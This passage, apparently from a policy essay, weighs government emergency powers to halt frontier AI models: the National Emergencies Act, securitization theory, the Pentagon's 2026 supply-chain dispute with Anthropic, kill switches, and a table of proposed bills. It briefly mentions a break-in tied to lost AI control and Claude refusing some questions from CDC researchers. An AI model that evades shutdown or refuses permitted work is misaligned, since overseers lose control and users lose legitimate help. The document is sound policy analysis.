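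The first premise is well supported. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 originally let Congress end an emergency by a resolution that didn't need the president's signature. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) explains that the Supreme Court ruled such resolutions unconstitutional in 1983. Congress now needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, a larger share than Democrats won in November 2026. According to *Reforming the National Emergencies Act*, a fact sheet from the government watchdog group POGO, there are more than 40 existing emergencies.

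The second premise fits the current administration better than earlier ones. President Trump declared a record nine national emergencies in the first eight months of his second term, according to Goitein's *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule* (2025). Diamond counted presidential orders containing the word "emergency", excluding those based on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and found that Trump issued about as many in one year as any other president since 2000 did in a whole tenure. The count is crude because it gives minor and sweeping orders equal weight.

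Diamond's best example is the energy emergency Trump declared on his first day back in office. Agencies used it to keep coal plants open and cut back environmental reviews, while the administration was blocking new wind farms. Free-market groups share the concern. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *The Dangerous Normalization of Emergency Powers* warns that a president could still use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to make economy-wide decisions without Congress. Egan and colleagues list the same law among the powers officials might use in an AI emergency.

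The third premise is the weakest. Diamond objects mainly that a declaration unlocks nearly 100 legal provisions with no further test, which leaves a court little to measure the president's actions against. Neither the AI Kill Switch Act nor the FRONTIER Act relies on a presidential declaration, and each defines the danger it covers. A dispute over a coal plant shows why a definition helps.

Consumers Energy had planned for years to retire its J.H. Campbell plant in Michigan, and the state's regulators and the regional grid operator had approved the plan, according to the D.C. Circuit's *People of the State of Michigan v. United States Department of Energy* (2026). In May 2025, just before the closure, the Energy Department used a 1935 emergency power to keep the plant running, citing the threat of outages and the electricity that data centers would need. The court vacated the order on September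 11, 2026, calling the power "a narrow, last-resort backstop". The department's own regulations define an emergency as an unexpected shortage of electricity, according to the law firm Benesch's *D.C. Circuit Rejects DOE's Use Of Emergency Authority* (2026). A plant retirement planned for years does not fit that definition well.

The ruling came late, however. The plant had by then run for about 16 months past its closing date, at a cost of $259 million, and the ruling didn't make it close immediately (Grist's *A federal judge just told Trump there's no ‘emergency'*). To keep a model offline for as long under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would need a provisional order, a final order and four renewals, with a new finding each time. The company could challenge the final order in court within weeks. These safeguards are a real improvement, but a model kept offline for 16 months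 would probably be obsolete when it returned.

### Treating AI as a security threat

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out securitization theory in 1998. In this theory, a political leader presents an issue as a threat to a community's survival and asks for measures outside the normal rules. If the audience accepts the claim, the issue moves out of ordinary politics. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026) summarizes the theory as holding that security is a status people give to an issue, not an objective condition.

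*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) applies the theory to advanced AI. The audience, which may be the public or a legislature, has to accept the claim and tolerate extraordinary measures. Abstract threats meet little resistance because people have no direct experience that contradicts the claim, and nobody has lived through a rapid capability gain. The paper also notes that security agencies can classify information, restrict who takes part and control how the public understands an issue.

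Secrecy limits open debate. The Trump administration's classified benchmark, unpublished testing framework and private letter on Fable 5 left outsiders with little to debate.

Plans for catastrophes also don't cover civil-rights harms such as hiring software that rejects qualified applicants, and officials may come to treat those harms as minor. Cooperation with rivals becomes harder too, because a government that describes AI as a contest for survival will struggle to explain why it shares incident data with China.

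The main reply is that the theory explains how an issue becomes a security matter, but not whether the threat is real. *High vs. Low AGI* accepts that if AI moved toward abilities that gave a decisive military advantage, the technical facts would increasingly support the security framing, whatever people had experienced.

Governments also have choices about how to respond to fears about AI. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* finds that institutions in the United States, the European Union and China turn similar fears into different kinds of rules. A plan with public criteria that legislators debate before a crisis preserves much more of ordinary politics than orders that officials improvise during one. The incident channel between the United States and China suggests that countries can treat AI as a security issue and still cooperate, though the channel is new and commits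 neither side to much.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Critics worry that officials could use a halt order to cripple a company they dislike. They assume that officials are willing to misuse security powers in this way and that courts can't stop them in time. A 2026 dispute tests both assumptions, although it concerned government contracts rather than an order to halt a model.

In late 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) sets out what happened next:

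- **February 24:** Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.
- **February 27:** President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company.
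- **March 3:** Hegseth signed the formal designation. The reasons were in a four-page memo written after the February announcements.
- **March 4:** The memo's author, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei about a new contract, "I think we are very close here."

Hegseth's two threats are hard to reconcile, since one implies that Anthropic is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential to national security. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it a fair process. The law behind the designation also required the Pentagon to determine in writing that milder measures weren't reasonably available. Lin found nothing in the record about which milder measures the Pentagon had considered.

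A month later, the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority said the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), another law firm's analysis, explains that Lin's case involved a law that requires the supplier to have a bad motive. The majority read the second law as covering any supplier whose product might reasonably be thought unreliable.

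The courts also differed over Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The appeals court relied partly on the refusal, while Lin noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)).

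Lin's ruling is good evidence that officials sometimes misuse security powers against a company they dislike. It is less clear whether courts can stop them in time. Her judgment came six months after the president's order. In April the D.C. Circuit had refused to suspend the parallel designation, weighing military needs during a war against the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

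The same court, with different judges, had ruled against the Energy Department two weeks before it ruled for the Pentagon. The cases differed in both law and subject. According to Steptoe, the judges in the Anthropic case resolved ambiguities in the government's favor because national security was involved. Officials defending an AI halt order would also appeal to national security, so securitization could affect how judges read a statute as well as how the public sees a threat.

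Anthropic's supporters in court included the American Civil Liberties Union, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Cato Institute. The Institute for Progress, which wants the government to be able to manage the pace of automated research, also joined a brief supporting Anthropic. Fear of misuse therefore extends to some who support a strong government role in AI.

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute defends the Pentagon's position. He agrees that "national security cannot become a phrase that ends judicial review", but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical military AI reserves control over lawful uses. His argument supports choosing another supplier, but not Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

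Defenders of a halt order can reply that officials already have plenty of discretion. Officials used contracting law against Anthropic in February and export law in June, without needing an AI emergency statute. A statute that required evidence and a hearing could narrow this discretion. The FRONTIER Act would bar officials from using export law when the reason is an imminent catastrophic risk, but it wouldn't prevent a ban on contracts. The appeals court's reasoning also suggests that a retaliatory order might stand under a law that doesn't address officials' motives. Congress could avoid this by expressly forbidding halt orders that punish a company for its speech or for refusing a contract.

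Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A Trump-aligned think tank opposed the request, citing Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models (Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). The request was still undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it.

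### Whether a shutdown would work

An order to a developer can't reach copies outside its control, such as public weights or a model running on foreign servers. The Anthropic case shows that the problem affects closed models too. The government didn't dispute that Anthropic cannot "access, alter, or shut down" Claude once it is running on Pentagon systems. The company also can't see what military users ask Claude. If Homeland Security ordered Anthropic to shut down every copy, the Pentagon would have to turn off its own copies.

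The AI Kill Switch Act also conflicts with Michael's memo, which described the possibility of Anthropic disabling Claude during a military operation as a serious risk. The Act would require companies to have this kind of ability. Congress could resolve the conflict by giving the Pentagon control of the switch for its own systems, but the Pentagon would then have to decide whether to obey a shutdown order during an operation.

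An emergency shutdown could do harm even if it works. After the president's February order, the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude immediately, and the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon gave its offices 180 days, even though it had called the risk unacceptable in its memo. The court record doesn't measure what these agencies lost, but the difference in timing suggests that replacing a chatbot in an office is much easier than replacing a model inside military systems. The agencies could also switch to other companies' models, but an order covering several leading developers at once would remove many of those alternatives.

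These objections are strongest for models already in wide use and much weaker for the tenfold research scenario. In that scenario, the model is unreleased, the developer holds every copy, and no hospital or bank depends on it. A halt would cost the company a great deal but would probably work if nobody had stolen the weights. This is a reason for officials to act before release when they can.

For released models, milder steps could limit the harm. Congress could require the ones that CISA would only consider under the Kill Switch Act, such as moving dependent services to a backup.

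### Prevention before response

Some AI safety advocates think emergency powers are the wrong priority. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Some AI disasters would be irreversible.
2. Officials can use an emergency power only after they recognize a trigger.
3. In the worst cases, they would recognize it too late.

One objection to emergency powers is that governments should concentrate instead on preventing dangerous systems from being built. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act and MIRI's proposed limits on chips and computing power both take this approach.

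Even the planners concede much of this. Gruetzemacher accepts that no response can help once regaining control is impossible. The Hugging Face break-in supports the third premise, since OpenAI had a warning more than a month earlier and didn't stop the test. A shutdown power might also reassure officials so much that they tolerate riskier development. Nobody has good evidence on how large this effect would be.

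The best reply is that prevention can fail, and a government that relied on it alone would then have no plan. Suppose, for illustration, that prevention stops half of all dangerous projects, that officials notice half of the rest in time, and that a halt works in four out of five of those cases. Emergency powers would then raise the share of dangerous projects stopped from 50% to 70%. They would add much less if officials rarely noticed in time, so the two sides differ mostly about how much warning to expect.

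Prevention would also need broad powers. A limit on computing would restrict many harmless projects. The proposed ban would create a permanent department with authority over AI, which would do little to reassure critics who fear concentrated power. Amodei's waiting period is a possible compromise, because it needs no emergency finding and would still let development continue.

### Safeguards in the bills and plans

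The usual safeguards are expiry dates, court review, votes by legislators and published criteria. The plans include them very unevenly:

| Measure | Expiry | Court review | Vote by legislators | Criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill | Up to a year for a presidential emergency | None for emergency orders in thezvi's summary | Congress must approve an extension | A national security risk from AI |
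| AI Kill Switch Act | None | Available at once | None | Four kinds of incident; a proportionate response |
| FRONTIER Act | 45 days, then up to 90 days at a time | Only constitutional claims before the final order | None | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| California's November proposals | When the danger passes | Available at once | None announced | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control |
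| Anthropic's June framework | Provisional measures lapse unless a judge upholds them | Possibly required for every remedy | None | Four violations, or an imminent catastrophe |
| Commerce Department's letter on Fable 5 | "Until further notice" | A customer sued | None | None published |

An expiry date does little to limit an emergency order if the official who issued it can also renew it. Trump extended the energy emergency for another year in January 2026 without further explanation. Requiring Congress to approve an emergency would be a stronger limit because the emergency would lapse if legislators did nothing. A majority in either chamber could then end it by refusing approval, whereas today it may take two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

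The U.S. House of Representatives' *Article One Act* (2026) would apply this idea to national emergencies in general. In October 2024 the ACLU and the Brennan Center joined conservative and free-market groups in asking Congress for reform. The effect might be modest, since the Congressional Budget Office expected Congress to approve most future declarations under a 2019 version, though perhaps with fewer or shorter emergencies (FAS, 2019). Diamond thinks Trump would almost certainly veto such a law. Congress could instead require a congressional vote in any bill that creates a new AI power, but that bill would need his signature too.

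Judges can be a better check on facts if they look closely. When an administration repeatedly abuses emergency powers, Diamond wants courts to hold evidentiary hearings and examine whether the official reason is the real one. To review an AI order, a judge would need technical advice and access to classified material. The FRONTIER Act's delay before full court review is hard to justify, because a judge could start examining the evidence while the order stayed in force.

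Criteria also need a public record. POGO recommends that each declaration come with a report to Congress, including how long the president expects the emergency to last, and that the report be updated every six months. The Brennan Center has raised concerns about "presidential emergency action documents", which rest on claims of emergency authority outside any statute. Little about them is public. Officials' advance plans for an AI emergency could become just as secret, but officials could avoid this by publishing the procedures and showing Congress the rest.

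These safeguards would slow officials very little if applied after an order took effect. Britain's 2004 Act works this way, but no government has used the Act's emergency powers, so nobody knows whether Parliament would reject a minister's order in the first week of a crisis.
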